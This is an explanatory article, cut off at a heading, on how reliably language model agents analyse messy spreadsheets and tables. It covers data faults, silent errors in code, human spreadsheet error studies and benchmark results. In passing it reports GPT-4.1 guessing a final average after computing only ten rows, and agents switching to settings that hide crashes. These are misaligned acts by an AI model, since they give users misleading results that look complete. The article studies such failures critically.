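# Can language model agents be trusted with messy tabular data?

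## What is messy tabular data, and how does an agent work on it?

Tabular data are facts laid out in rows and columns, such as a clinic's patient list, a shop's sales records or a household budget. Most are kept in databases or in spreadsheet programs such as Microsoft Excel, and many are messy, with faults such as blanks, typing errors or unexplained headings. Analysts have long had to clean such data before using them, and they can now hand the job to a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that produces text and program code. An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as a program that runs Python code and reading their output before it answers. Whether anyone should rely on that answer depends on what is wrong with the table and how much of it the model reads.

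### Database tables and spreadsheets

A database table has a strict layout. Each row holds one record, each column holds one kind of fact in one type (a date, a whole number, a piece of text), and the software normally refuses an entry of the wrong type. In *Tidy Data* (2014), the statistician Hadley Wickham described the same ideal in analysts' terms: each variable is a column, each observation is a row, and each type of thing observed has its own table. The guide to tidyr, Wickham's software for rearranging tables, equates this with Edgar Codd's third normal form, a rule for relational databases that keeps a fact from being stored in several places, where the copies could come to disagree. A table's schema describes its column names, the type and unit of each column, and how the table links to others. Often nobody has written the schema down, or the headings are misleading. Working out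 the schema from the data is called schema inference.

Spreadsheets impose no fixed structure on data. A cell can hold a number, a sentence or a formula that computes its value from other cells. One sheet can hold three small tables with a chart between them, and hidden rows or sheets can still count toward the totals. *Data Organization in Spreadsheets* (Broman and Woo, 2018) describes the files that collaborators send to a working statistician. Some have two rows of headings, with "week 4" in a merged cell above the columns for date, weight and glucose. In others, a date appears once and the blank cells under it mean "same as above", so anyone who sorts the rows may permanently lose track of which dates they belong to. Some files mix averages with the raw measurements. A person can read such a sheet without much trouble, but a program needs one rectangle with a single row of headings, which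 is the layout Broman and Woo recommend.

Tabular data can be messy because entries are wrong or because correct entries are arranged awkwardly. The tidyr guide shows a music chart with a separate column for each week, which makes the ranks easier to type in but harder to average over weeks.

### Kinds of mess

*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, for imperfect tables. It illustrates the faults in such tables with three taxi rides and the question of what the average fare per mile was.

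| Ride | Pickup | Drop-off | Miles | Fare ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R001 | 08:15 | 08:45 | 5.3 | 18.50 |
| R002 | 14:30 | 15:10 | 8.2 | 25.00 |
| R003 | 14:50 | 15:40 | 7.0 | 28.75 |

Almost everything that goes wrong in real files could go wrong in this one.

| Kind of mess | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing value | The distance of R002 is blank |
| Placeholder | 9999 or −1 stands where a fare should be |
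| Outlier | A short ride costs $10,000 |
| Inconsistent format | One fare reads "$18.50", the next 25.00 |
| Contradiction between columns | The drop-off comes before the pickup |
| Duplicate | The same ride appears as R001 and as r-001 |
| Shifted or merged cells | The fares sit one row too low, each beside the wrong ride |
| Undocumented code or unit | A column headed "dist" could be in miles or kilometres |
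| Faulty formula | A total stops at row 500 of a 600-row sheet |

A data artifact is a fault in the data that changes an analysis if the analyst ignores it. Gu and colleagues test five types, which correspond to the first five rows of the list. *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (Dutta, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) instead divides faults into structural and semantic distortions. A structural distortion is a fault of layout, such as a column shifted down by one row or two cells run together. A semantic distortion leaves the layout intact but makes the content wrong, as when a letter S replaces a 5 or a column of weights is labelled "cubic centimetres". The two classifications overlap, so a systolic blood pressure below the diastolic one is both a semantic distortion and a data artifact.

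Some of these faults are much harder to notice than others. A blank is visible in a single cell, but finding a contradiction requires comparing two columns, and finding a wrong unit may require knowing how far apart the two addresses are. Finding duplicates requires judging whether two differently written records describe the same thing, a task that *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls entity matching. Broman and Woo advise against using the numeric placeholder −999 for missing data because a reader can easily mistake it for a measurement.

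Blank cells can look identical in a file but mean different things. In the tidyr guide's example, the count of pregnant men is blank because there is nothing to count, and an analyst can safely drop it. Other cells are blank because someone should have taken a measurement but didn't, and the analyst needs to keep track of those.

### How a table reaches a model

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), but a table has two dimensions, so people usually write the table out as text in Markdown (which separates cells with vertical bars), HTML, JSON or LaTeX. *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that Markdown takes fewer tokens and that HTML and LaTeX may preserve more of the structure. LaTeX, for instance, has a command for a heading that spans several columns. *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (Wu, Ritter and Xu, 2025) points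 out that other formats may lose that structure. In plain Markdown, the merged "week 4" heading would sit above the date column only, with nothing above weight and glucose.

Direct prompting means giving the model the table as text and asking for the answer, with no tool to run code. Length limits this method, because practical spreadsheets often have thousands of rows and columns, more than current models handle efficiently, according to *Towards Robust Real-World Spreadsheet Understanding with Multi-Agent Multi-Format Reasoning* (2026). Text also drops formatting, which can carry meaning. *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (2026) lists bold type, background colours, borders and number formats as possible signs of a heading, a subtotal or a cell that needs attention.

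An image of the table keeps those signs, but a large table blurs when shrunk to a fixed number of pixels, and a program cannot easily compute with an image.

The remaining option is to hand over the file itself. In one of the set-ups that Dutta and colleagues use, the table goes straight into a sandbox, an isolated computer where the model's programs run, and the prompt contains no preview. Code execution means letting the model write programs, run them on the data and read the results. It removes most of the worry about length, because a program can go through a million rows while the model reads only the output, but the model misses anything the program doesn't print. The common tools for opening spreadsheets also leave things out. By default pandas, the Python library that most analysts use for tables, returns the last stored value of a formula instead of the formula, and it reads hidden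 rows without marking them as hidden.

Some systems combine these methods. Some pass the model only the schema and a few sample rows, which works when the table is already well structured. The spreadsheet framework in *Towards Robust Real-World Spreadsheet Understanding with Multi-Agent Multi-Format Reasoning* gives the model small regions one at a time, as program output, images and LaTeX.

### The agent's loop

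Suppose the taxi file has 5,000 rides, and a user uploads it and asks for the average fare per mile. A typical agent proceeds roughly as follows.

1. It inspects the file. The model writes a few lines of Python that open the file and print the column names, the type of each column and perhaps the first five rows.
2. It writes code for the question, here a short program that adds up the fares, adds up the miles and divides.
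3. It reads what comes back. In Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, which lets the company's Claude models run programs, this consists of the printed output, any error messages and a return code, with 0 for success.
4. It revises the program and runs it again, or it answers the user in words.

The model also decides whether to run code. According to Anthropic, Claude runs code for requests such as data analysis and file parsing, but answers simple arithmetic directly.

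An agent revises its code mostly when the code crashes. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* lets a model keep rewriting and rerunning failed code until it runs to the end. A wrong number doesn't trigger these retries, so the model has to notice the problem from the output it has printed. If it has printed only the first five of 5,000 rows, it won't see that the fare in row 3,112 is −1.

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an inspection can prove more when it covers every value. If a program lists every value in a country column and finds only "USA" and "Canada", then a filter for "United States" is certainly a mistake. If the model has seen only a sample of the column, the filter could still be correct, because "United States" may appear in the rows it hasn't seen.

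### How a program runs cleanly and returns a wrong number

The fares of the three taxi rides add up to $72.25 and the distances to 20.5 miles, so the average fare per mile is $3.52. According to pandas' *Working with missing data*, the library treats missing values as zero when it takes a sum. If the distance of R002 is deleted, the program therefore divides all three fares by the miles of only two rides, 72.25 by 12.3, and prints $5.87. Leaving out the incomplete ride would have given $3.84. If the distance is restored and the fare of R003 is replaced by −1, the program prints $2.07, because −1 is a valid number in Python.

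Text in a number column can be worse, because the agent's loop may cause the wrong answer. Suppose the fare for R001 is the text "$18.50". By default, the pandas function that converts text to numbers stops with an error, which is the useful outcome. Its "coerce" setting instead turns anything it can't read into a missing value. A model that rewrites its code until the crash goes away may well choose that setting. The program then runs, drops the first fare, keeps the first ride's miles and prints $2.62.

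A wrong result that arrives with no error message or warning is a silent error. Bad cells are only one source. Many silent errors arise when a program opens or combines tables:

- *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a task in which an agent must average an index of geomagnetic activity from three files of hourly measurements that have no row of headings. The usual pandas command takes the first row of measurements for column names, and a later merge then produces a table 260 times too long, with no error at any point.

 

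- *DataSage* (2025) gives the example of a summer marketing campaign. One table stores its dates as text and the other stores them as dates, so the join returns no rows, and the agent concludes that the campaign had no impact on sales.
- An agent that Yan and colleagues examined had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without saying which row belonged with which, and delivered a tidy table of 25 rows, every entry of one list paired with every entry of the other.

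Even when the data is flawless, a program can compute something other than what was asked. In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) imagine an analyst who asks for the region that earned the most per active customer last quarter, not counting trial accounts. A query that computes total revenue instead, or includes the trial accounts, also runs without errors and returns the name of a region.

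Even a careful reader can miss errors in an agent's output. In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), models prepared data from a long-running survey. The weakest model's scripts ran without warnings and its variables looked well formed, so the errors only showed up in a cell-by-cell comparison with a correct version. Someone who gives an agent real work seldom has a correct version to compare against.

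### What "trusted" could mean

The simplest test is whether the answer is right. Most benchmarks measure this, but it is an incomplete test because a wrong calculation can produce the right answer. The query that leaves the trial accounts in may still name the correct region this quarter, then name the wrong one next quarter. Dutta and Moharir therefore argue for checking the recorded computation as well as the result.

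Another test is whether the agent gets the answer right every time. Language models can respond differently to the same request, so researchers run a task repeatedly and report several figures. Pass@1 is the average success rate of one attempt, pass@5 is the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts, and pass^5 is the share solved in all five. If an agent has a pass@1 of 80% and its failures occur at random, its pass@5 is above 99.9% and its pass^5 is only about 33% (0.8^5). If it always fails on the same fifth of the tasks, all three figures are 80%. The second kind of agent is easier to work with because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

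Some faults have no correct repair, and for these the sensible test is whether the agent reports the doubtful data. An agent can't recover the missing distance of R002 from the taxi table. An answer of $3.84 is defensible if the agent tells the user that it is based on only two of the three rides, and misleading otherwise. A fare of −1 could be a typing error, a refund or a code for "no charge", and only the people who keep the records can say which.

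Finally, an agent should leave good data alone. Zhou and colleagues observe that older cleaning procedures, which rely on hand-written rules, are prone to introducing new errors as they correct old ones. Broman and Woo describe how Excel may convert the gene symbol "Oct-4" to a date. An agent does the same kind of harm if it deletes a $600 fare as an outlier when the passenger really did ride to another city. The damage lasts longer than a wrong answer would, because it affects everyone who later opens the cleaned file. But an agent can also be too cautious. If it asks about every unusual fare in a file of 5,000 rides, it hands most of the work back to the user.

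## How often are spreadsheets wrong when people make them?

An agent that gets some spreadsheets wrong may still be the better choice if people would get more of them wrong. Researchers have measured people's spreadsheet mistakes since the 1980s, and their best-known figure is that about 94% of business spreadsheets contain errors. That figure comes from audits of fewer than 90 spreadsheets, and the auditors defined errors differently.

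### Where the 94% figure comes from

The 94% figure is older than it often looks. The journalist Pastor presented it as a new result in *A New Study Says 94% of Excel Tables Contain Errors*, but *Spreadsheet quality assurance* (Poon, Lau and colleagues, 2023), a review of 122 papers, gives it in the introduction and cites earlier work for it. *ExceLint* (Barowy, Berger and Zorn, 2018), which describes a tool for finding faulty formulas, puts the figure at "more than 95%" and credits a 2015 study.

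The 94% figure comes from Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii, who compiled other people's audits from about 1995 to 2004. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) lists 85 spreadsheets. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) reproduces a version with 88, including three workbooks from an industrial firm. In both versions, 94% of the spreadsheets contained errors. The table below uses the longer version. Its cell error rate is the percentage of cells in which the auditors found a mistake.

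| Audit | Spreadsheets | Share with errors | Cell error rate | What the auditors counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks (1995) | 1 | 100% | 1.2% | Errors that a team of three found by inspecting the cells |
| Coopers and Lybrand (1997) | 23 | 91% | Not reported | Results that were off by at least 5% |
| KPMG (1998) | 22 | 91% | Not reported | "Major" errors |
| Lukasik (1998) | 2 | 100% | 2.2% | Errors that came to light when the auditor rebuilt the model in other software |
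| Butler (2000) | 7 | 86% | 0.4% | Errors large enough to mean more tax was due |
| Clermont and colleagues (2002) | 3 | 100% | 3.0% | Faults of every kind, most of which left the numbers right |
| Lawrence and Lee (2004) | 30 | 100% | 6.9% | Formulas that an auditor queried in a first version |
| All | 88 | 94% | 5.2% | |

In whole files, that is 83 spreadsheets with errors and five without.

The result depends heavily on which audits go into the average. An earlier table in *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) covers 367 spreadsheets, of which only 24% had errors. Most of the difference comes from 273 small-business files that British tax inspectors had checked by 1992. The inspectors reported only errors that called for more tax, and they found them in 11% of the files. Panko later averaged only the seven most recent audits, reasoning that auditing methods had improved. That choice is fair,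 since an inspector looking for unpaid tax will pass over most other mistakes, but it also removed most of the small businesses from the sample.

Commercial auditing firms did most of the audits that remained, and companies are unlikely to pay for audits of minor spreadsheets such as staff holiday lists. Lawrence and Lee's 30 spreadsheets were models for financing large projects, with an average of 2,182 unique formulas each. (A formula copied down a column counts once.) Pryor (2008), in *Correctness is not enough*, points out that the bias could go in either direction, because owners may send in spreadsheets they already distrust or valuable ones that people have checked before. The 94% describes important workbooks from around 2000 that somebody thought worth auditing, so it can't be applied to every spreadsheet in an office.

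The average cell error rate of 5.2% has even weaker support. Only 43 of the 88 spreadsheets have a cell error rate, and 30 of those are Lawrence and Lee's. Their 6.9% is the share of unique formulas that an auditor questioned on first reading. Some of those formulas may have been correct, and the developers then revised each model six times on average before finishing it. The average for the other 13 spreadsheets is about 1.3%. Powell and colleagues also object that three of the seven audits were never published and that most gave little or no definition of an error. They conclude that nobody can say accurately how common spreadsheet errors are, although they don't believe the true rate is negligible.

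### How many of the errors matter

Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, writes that "show stopper" errors occur in only about 5% of spreadsheets. This figure is an estimate from experience and, according to Powell and colleagues' review, comes from 2003 interviews with consultants who audited spreadsheets for a living.

The KPMG audit found "major" errors in 91% of its files, far more than the 5%, but the two figures are probably based on very different thresholds. Panko and Ordway (2008), in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, explain that KPMG counted a spreadsheet as incorrect only if the error would make a difference to decision makers. A forecast that is 6% too high matters to someone setting a budget, but few people would call it a show stopper.

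In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007) corrected the errors they found in 25 spreadsheets to see which results changed. The spreadsheets came from five organisations, five from each: two consulting companies, a financial firm, a manufacturer and a college. Two researchers audited each file independently, pooled their lists of suspicious items, and went through every item with the person who had built the spreadsheet.

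The researchers raised 381 issues, and the builders' answers reduced these to 117 errors. So fewer than a third of the things that looked wrong to a trained auditor were errors, which is another reason to distrust Lawrence and Lee's 6.9%. Nine of the 25 spreadsheets had no errors. Correcting 47 of the 117 errors changed nothing, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell but that cell held the same value as the right one. The query that includes the trial accounts and still names the correct region has the same kind of error. Most of the other errors were small, but the largest came to more than $100 million.

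*Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (Bradley and McDaid, 2009) breaks these results down by file. Of the 25 spreadsheets, ten had errors that changed a number, six had only errors with no effect, and nine had no errors. So 64% contained an error, and 40% contained one that changed a number. The sample is small and the owners had volunteered, but these figures are better evidence than the 94% because the builders confirmed every error.

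Five of the nine clean files came from one small consulting firm. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence (2008)* calls this anomalous at first sight, since every other study had found errors. It argues that nobody produces a large error-free spreadsheet by chance, so the firm must have tested its workbooks repeatedly or had some other unusually good process. Powell and colleagues say the firm's culture demanded excellence.

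People did not seem to take more care when more was at stake. One of the best spreadsheets assigned doctors and nurses to shifts at a medical practice, where the worst likely outcome was an awkward rota. Some of the most confusing and error-prone ones calculated billions of dollars in tax liabilities for a financial firm. When the researchers pointed out a mistake, some of the spreadsheets' creators said they had known the formula "wasn't quite right" but that it gave the right answer.

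The same team had earlier audited 50 spreadsheets without access to the people who built them. Bradley and McDaid report that 1.79% of the 270,722 formula cells had a fault and 0.87% gave a wrong result. The other faults were poor practice, such as typing a number into a formula that should refer to a cell. These figures are probably too low. Powell and colleagues say they sometimes accepted a suspicious formula because they couldn't be sure it was wrong. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software (2010)* adds that the auditors averaged only 3.25 hours on each file, and that human reviewers miss many errors even when they have more time.

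These audits also can't cover many errors in the data itself. Powell and colleagues found that the data in most spreadsheets were undocumented and that there was no practical way to check them. An auditor can see that a total leaves out a row, but not that a clerk typed 530 for 350 or recorded kilometres as miles. The human baseline therefore mostly covers formula errors. Nobody knows how often people overlook a placeholder or misread a heading in their own files, so there is little to compare an agent with on those faults.

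### From one wrong formula to a wrong workbook

In laboratory studies, researchers set the problem and know the answer, so they can find every error. Participants read a short description and build a small spreadsheet from it. In one widely used task, they calculate the cost of building two walls, each built by two people working three eight-hour days. Participants in one study often forgot to multiply by the number of people, days or hours.

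Panko puts the average cell error rate at 3.9% across 14 studies in which 967 people made spreadsheets alone. This rate counts only original mistakes, so if a wrong price makes a total wrong, only the price counts. Programmers make mistakes at a similar rate. Four large sets of industrial inspections found errors in between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines of code.

Error rates vary widely around the average. Panko's 2000 paper lists laboratory rates from about 1% to 21%, though the highest figure includes slips that people had not yet had a chance to correct. In one experiment, the cell error rate was 4.6% for people working alone and 1.0% for groups of three on the same task. People also underestimated how likely they were to have made an error. In another experiment, the median participant put that chance at 10%, but 86% had made one.

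A small cell error rate can still produce a large share of faulty workbooks. Suppose a person gets each formula wrong with probability *p*. The chance of getting one formula right is then 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting *n* formulas all right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one error is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a final figure depends on 25 linked formulas and the cell error rate *p* is 3.9%, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.961^25, or about 63%. For 100 formulas, it is about 98%. Even at a cell error rate of 1%, the chance is 22% for 25 formulas and 63% for 100.

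Pryor applied the same calculation to six spreadsheets from professional reviews, which had between 37 and 351 unique formulas. If 1% of unique formulas were wrong, the chance of at least one error in a spreadsheet would range from 31% to 97%. Pryor couldn't easily test these predictions, because most spreadsheets have no written specification to check them against.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one formula does not change the chance of a mistake in another. Copying formulas breaks this assumption. If someone writes a wrong formula and drags it down 500 rows, one mistake produces 500 wrong cells. In the audit of 50 spreadsheets, a single mistake affected about ten cells on average. Bradley and McDaid therefore treat a block of copied formulas as one formula and assume that the blocks are independent of one another.

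That is still a strong assumption, because errors cluster by person and by file. In Powell and colleagues' study of 25 spreadsheets, two files from one organisation held 66 of the 117 errors, while two other files from the same organisation had none. If half of all builders never made a mistake and the other half got 7.8% of their formulas wrong, the average cell error rate would still be 3.9%, but only about half of the 100-formula workbooks would contain an error, instead of 98%. So the formula tends to overstate how many workbooks are faulty, and it can't show how far off the final figure is.

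Comparisons of how well agents and people build workbooks have to use the same measure for both. Many benchmarks report task accuracy, the share of tasks in which the whole output is correct. An agent that gets 99% of its formulas right, and whose errors are independent, would produce a flawless 100-formula workbook only 37% of the time. Its task accuracy would look poor, even though its cell error rate would be about a quarter of the average for people in the laboratory.

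### What thousands of Enron files can show

The 100-formula workbook is fairly large. The evidence on size comes from the energy company Enron, whose employees' emails became public during the legal investigation of its collapse. *Enron's Spreadsheets and Related Emails* (Hermans and Murphy-Hill, 2014) analysed 15,770 spreadsheets attached to those emails and found formulas in 9,120 of them. This sample is far broader than those in the audits, because nobody chose the files for their importance or their faults.

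Panko cites the files' total of more than 20 million formulas as a reason to think that 100 linked cells are plausible, but a few giant files account for much of that total. The average spreadsheet with formulas has 2,223 of them, while *Enron versus EUSES* (Jansen, 2015) reports a median of 128. Most of those are copies. The median number of unique formulas is 14, and three quarters of the files have 50 or fewer. Chains of calculation are usually short, although one was 1,205 cells long.

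A spreadsheet with 14 unique formulas has about a 43% chance of containing at least one error at the laboratory rate of 3.9% per formula, and a 13% chance at a rate of 1%. An ordinary office spreadsheet is therefore much more likely to be free of formula errors than the 94% figure suggests.

Hermans and Murphy-Hill searched for cells in which Excel displays an error value, such as #DIV/0! for a division by zero or #REF! for a reference to a cell that no longer exists. They found at least one such cell in each of 2,205 files, or 24% of those with formulas. A formula that adds up the wrong column displays an ordinary number, and Hermans and Murphy-Hill could not tell that it was wrong without knowing what its author intended. The 24% therefore excludes silent errors, so it is not a reason to think the 94% is too high.

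### Failures that became public

Some silent errors come to light later, when the damage is large enough for someone to investigate. The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG) keeps an archive of these "horror stories". Thorne and Collins (2026) cleaned up the archive and added recent cases for *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, for a total of 121 incidents from 1995 to 2026. They sorted the cases into categories with initial help from ChatGPT, then checked each one by hand.

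Ordinary mistakes account for 71 of the 121 errors: 35 in formulas or logic, 19 in data entry and 17 in moving or rearranging data. In a recent example from 2026, a single row had shifted in the Excel file that distributed state education money in California, and Sutter County received about $105 million instead of $25 million. The county noticed and gave the money back. This is the same kind of structural distortion as in the taxi table, where the fares sit one row too low.

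Most of the other incidents involved no identifiable calculation error, or involved one only indirectly. In 12 cases, for instance, someone shared a file without realising that it contained hidden rows, sheets or other data.

The best-known formula error is in a 2010 paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff of Harvard, which reported that economies grow much more slowly when government debt exceeds 90% of a year's national output. Politicians in several countries used the finding to argue for spending cuts. When other researchers obtained the spreadsheet, they found that the formula for the average left out five countries. *Damn Excel* (Gandel, 2013) reported that Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the error in an email to reporters. Hermans and Murphy-Hill write that the error reversed the paper's main findings, but Thorne and Collins note that the critics also disputed other parts of the method,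 so the formula error isn't solely to blame.

In JPMorgan's "London Whale" affair of 2012, a spreadsheet model of risk divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so this kind of mistake halves the result, and the model made the bank's positions look safer than they were. The bank's inquiry found that staff had approved the model under pressure and kept it running by copying and pasting data by hand.

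Geneticists have lost data to Excel even when no one wrote a wrong formula. Excel turns gene symbols such as SEPT1 into dates when someone enters them or opens a file containing them, the same conversion that Broman and Woo describe for "Oct-4". It gives no warning, and the cell then contains a valid date. A 2016 study of 35,175 Excel files published alongside scientific papers found such errors throughout the literature. In 2020 the body that names human genes changed some of the names to avoid the problem, but a follow-up study found that errors were still appearing.

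These cases show how spreadsheets fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often. To calculate a rate, we would need to count all the errors and all the spreadsheets in which they could have occurred, and the archive provides neither count. Barowy and colleagues cite an estimate of 750 million Excel users, but nobody knows how many files they have made. An error enters the archive only if it does visible harm, someone traces it to a spreadsheet, and a journalist or an official report describes it. The archive therefore omits mistakes that colleagues catch quickly and those that nobody notices.

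Even the shares within the archive are hard to interpret, because one entry can represent a single typing error or thousands of files. Only six of the 121 incidents involve format conversions and size limits, yet the gene name errors alone affected a whole field of research. The archive has 16 incidents for 1995 to 2009 and 42 for 2020 to 2026, but this increase is also hard to interpret because Thorne and Collins searched systematically for cases from mid-2024 onward. That would raise the later count even if spreadsheets had not become any worse.

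The archive is more useful as a source of tests. A researcher can shift one row in a clean file, delete a minus sign, or let Excel convert a few gene names, then see whether an agent or a person notices.

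## What does running code fix, and what does it leave broken?

A language model that can run code gets its arithmetic right and can handle tables far too long to add up by reading. It still makes many of the same mistakes with faulty data, because a correct program includes a fare of −1 in an average just as it would a real fare. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that gave the same models the same questions with and without a Python interpreter.

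### Where reading alone fails

Early tests made models look better with tables than they were. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciTaRC* that benchmarks such as WikiTableQuestions (2015) and TabFact (2020) used fairly clean tables and simple questions. TQA-Bench (2024) added larger sets of linked tables, but its questions were multiple choice. Wolff and Hulsebos (2025) asked for open answers instead in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* On tables of 8,000 tokens, the small model Qwen2.5 then scored about 30 percentage points lower on averages and 60 points lower on subtractions.

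Their best model, GPT-4o-mini from July 2024, got 70% of simple lookups right on 2,000-token tables and 64% on 8,000-token tables. Its accuracy on sums fell from 38% to 15%. A sum requires the model to find every relevant cell and keep a correct running total, so each extra row adds a chance of error, whereas a lookup needs only one cell. These models are very outdated, but the same pattern appears in *TableRoute* (Wang, Gan and Qi, 2026), whose main models date from 2024. Accuracy generally fell as tables grew, most steeply for questions that needed totals or other arithmetic.

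Sometimes a model doesn't attempt the full calculation. Gu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a clean table of 171 New York taxi rides and asked for the average amount paid per mile. The model worked out the amount per mile for ten rides, got an average of 6.80, and then answered 7.13 "considering the overall distribution". A user who saw only the final number would have no reason to suspect it was a guess.

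Faults in the table can also lower accuracy, though the early evidence is uneven. When Wolff and Hulsebos deleted one cell that the answer depended on, the accuracy of Llama 3.1, another small model, fell from 16% to 8% on sums, but Qwen2.5's rose slightly. Part of the difficulty is the scoring, which counted a missing value as zero. This is reasonable for a sum but hard to defend for an average. Between 44% and 60% of the models' answers mentioned the missing value, but only 6% to 27% mentioned duplicate rows, which cut both models' accuracy on averages by nearly half. Shuffling the columns lowered their accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points.

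The order of the rows matters too, even for newer models. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, moved the faulty rows of 60 tables up or down without changing their contents, then asked models to list them. Without code, GPT-5 Mini found all the faulty rows 44% of the time when they were near the top and 61% when they were near the bottom. Code checks every row in the same way, and with it the figures were 69% and 72%, a difference small enough to be chance.

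### RADAR: the same questions on clean and damaged tables

RADAR, which Gu and colleagues released in June 2025, separates the difficulty of the arithmetic from the difficulty of the data artifacts. Twelve data scientists chose real tables on subjects such as health, education and football, cleaned them, and wrote 53 questions, each with a single correct answer. For each question, a team wrote programs that introduce up to five of the artifact types listed earlier into the table. RADAR's "bad values" are placeholders and other obvious errors, such as "TEST".

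Each program changes at least one cell but no more than 10% of the rows. The changed cells affect the calculation, so working directly from the damaged table gives a wrong answer or an error. The program also produces a repaired table, from which the benchmark computes the correct answer. The 2,980 test cases vary in the fault, the number of columns and the length of the table.

The prompt included a warning about all five types of fault, with examples, and instructions to correct a bad value where the table allowed it and otherwise discard the row. Without code, a model had to work out its answer in text, while with code it could run Python in up to five steps and also had the whole table in its prompt. The results below are for tables of about 8,000 tokens and ten columns. OpenAI's o4-mini is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, while GPT-4.1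 is not a reasoning model.

| Table | o4-mini, no code | o4-mini, code | GPT-4.1, no code | GPT-4.1, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83% | 100% | 17% | 98% |
| Outliers | 56% | 83% | 6% | 60% |
| Inconsistent formats | 74% | 79% | 28% | 74% |
| Missing values | 49% | 51% | 13% | 38% |
| Bad values | 59% | 55% | 11% | 42% |
| Contradictions | 32% | 41% | 13% | 30% |

GPT-4.1 could hardly do the arithmetic without code, so code raised all its scores. The o4-mini results are better evidence of how code affects errors caused by data faults, because that model could already do most of the arithmetic. With code, it scored perfectly on clean tables and much higher on tables with outliers. It got 27 of 53 tables right on missing values, up from 26, and 29 on bad values, down from 31, so neither change means much.

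The result for missing values doesn't hold for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, rose from 51% to 74% on missing values when it could run code. But it gained only about two points on contradictions and lost about two on bad values, which suggests that those two kinds of fault are harder to fix by running code.

These scores are not a reliable guide to error rates on ordinary office files. Gu and colleagues asked their experts for tasks that leading models would get wrong once the data was damaged, so the benchmark is harder than a random sample of work. It is easier in other ways, because each table has only one type of fault and the prompt includes a warning. Because of that warning, we can't tell from the scores whether an agent would look for faults without being told to.

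### The taxi rides in code

The three taxi rides from RADAR's illustration show why some faults give way to code and others don't. They covered 5.3, 8.2 and 7.0 miles and cost $18.50, $25.00 and $28.75. RADAR's taxi task divides cost by distance for each ride and then takes the mean. The rates are 3.49, 3.05 and 4.11, so the answer is $3.55. (The earlier $3.52 came from dividing total fares by total miles, which gives long rides more weight.)

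An agent that doesn't check for faults needs only the first line of Python in the block below. If the last fare is −1.00, that line still runs and prints 2.13. Keeping only positive fares takes one more line and gives 3.27. The third program is for a different fault, where the third ride's distance is given as 70.0 miles instead of 7.0.

```python
# Calculate from the table as it stands
(df["fare"] / df["miles"]).mean()

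# Drop rides with an impossible fare
ok = df[df["fare"] > 0]
(ok["fare"] / ok["miles"]).mean()

# Drop rides with an impossible speed
hours = (df["dropoff"] - df["pickup"]).dt.total_seconds() / 3600
ok = df[df["miles"] / hours < 60]
(ok["fare"] / ok["miles"]).mean()
```

The same approach covers the other faults. In each row of this table, only the fault named is present.

| Fault | First line of code prints | What the agent must add | Result |
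|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | Nothing | 3.55 |
| Second distance is blank | 3.80 | Nothing, because pandas skips the ride | 3.80 |
| First fare reads "$18.50" | An error message | Remove the dollar sign | 3.55 |
| First fare is $10,000 | 631.32 | Drop fares above, say, $500 | 3.58 |
| Last fare is −1.00 | 2.13 | Drop fares of zero or less | 3.27 |
| Last distance is 70.0 | 2.32 | Drop rides faster than 60 miles an hour | 3.27 |

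An average of $631 a mile is obviously wrong, and printing the highest value in each column would reveal the cause. That probably explains much of o4-mini's gain on outliers. An average of $2.13 seems normal, so the agent has to go looking for the −1.

The wrong distance is even harder to detect, because a 70-mile taxi ride and a $28.75 fare are each possible. The agent can find the error only by comparing the distance with the pickup and drop-off times, which would mean the taxi averaged 84 miles an hour. The question doesn't mention those times. Python makes the comparison easy, but the model first has to decide to make it.

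Gu and colleagues describe a similar failure by o3-mini, which was working without code. The model was asked how many people finished a race before noon. One runner started at 08:00 and took 25 hours and 31 minutes, but the table gave the finish time as 21:31 the next day instead of 09:31. The model went through the finish times correctly but never compared them with the start times and durations, so its total was wrong. Code would have made the counting quicker, but the answer would still have been wrong without that comparison.

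The blank distance does no harm here only because the program divides before it averages. When a program sums fares and miles separately, the same blank produces the $5.87 from the earlier example. So an agent can handle a missing value correctly without detecting it, and a small change to the formula can make the answer wrong.

Hasty fixes are also a danger with inconsistent formats. RADAR stores every cell as text, so an agent has to convert columns to numbers before calculating anything. In one printed run, Gemini 2.5 Pro converted every column using pandas' "coerce" setting. Applied to "$18.50", that setting would drop the first ride and give 3.58.

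Even a successful run can depend on luck. When DeepSeek-V3 calculated the return on a list of films, it cleaned the budget column by deleting every character except digits and full stops. The answer was right, but a neighbouring column held the entry "$10,823,267 2013 adjusted dollars". The same rule would have joined the year to the amount and turned $10.8 million into $108 billion.

### Dropping a row or working out the value

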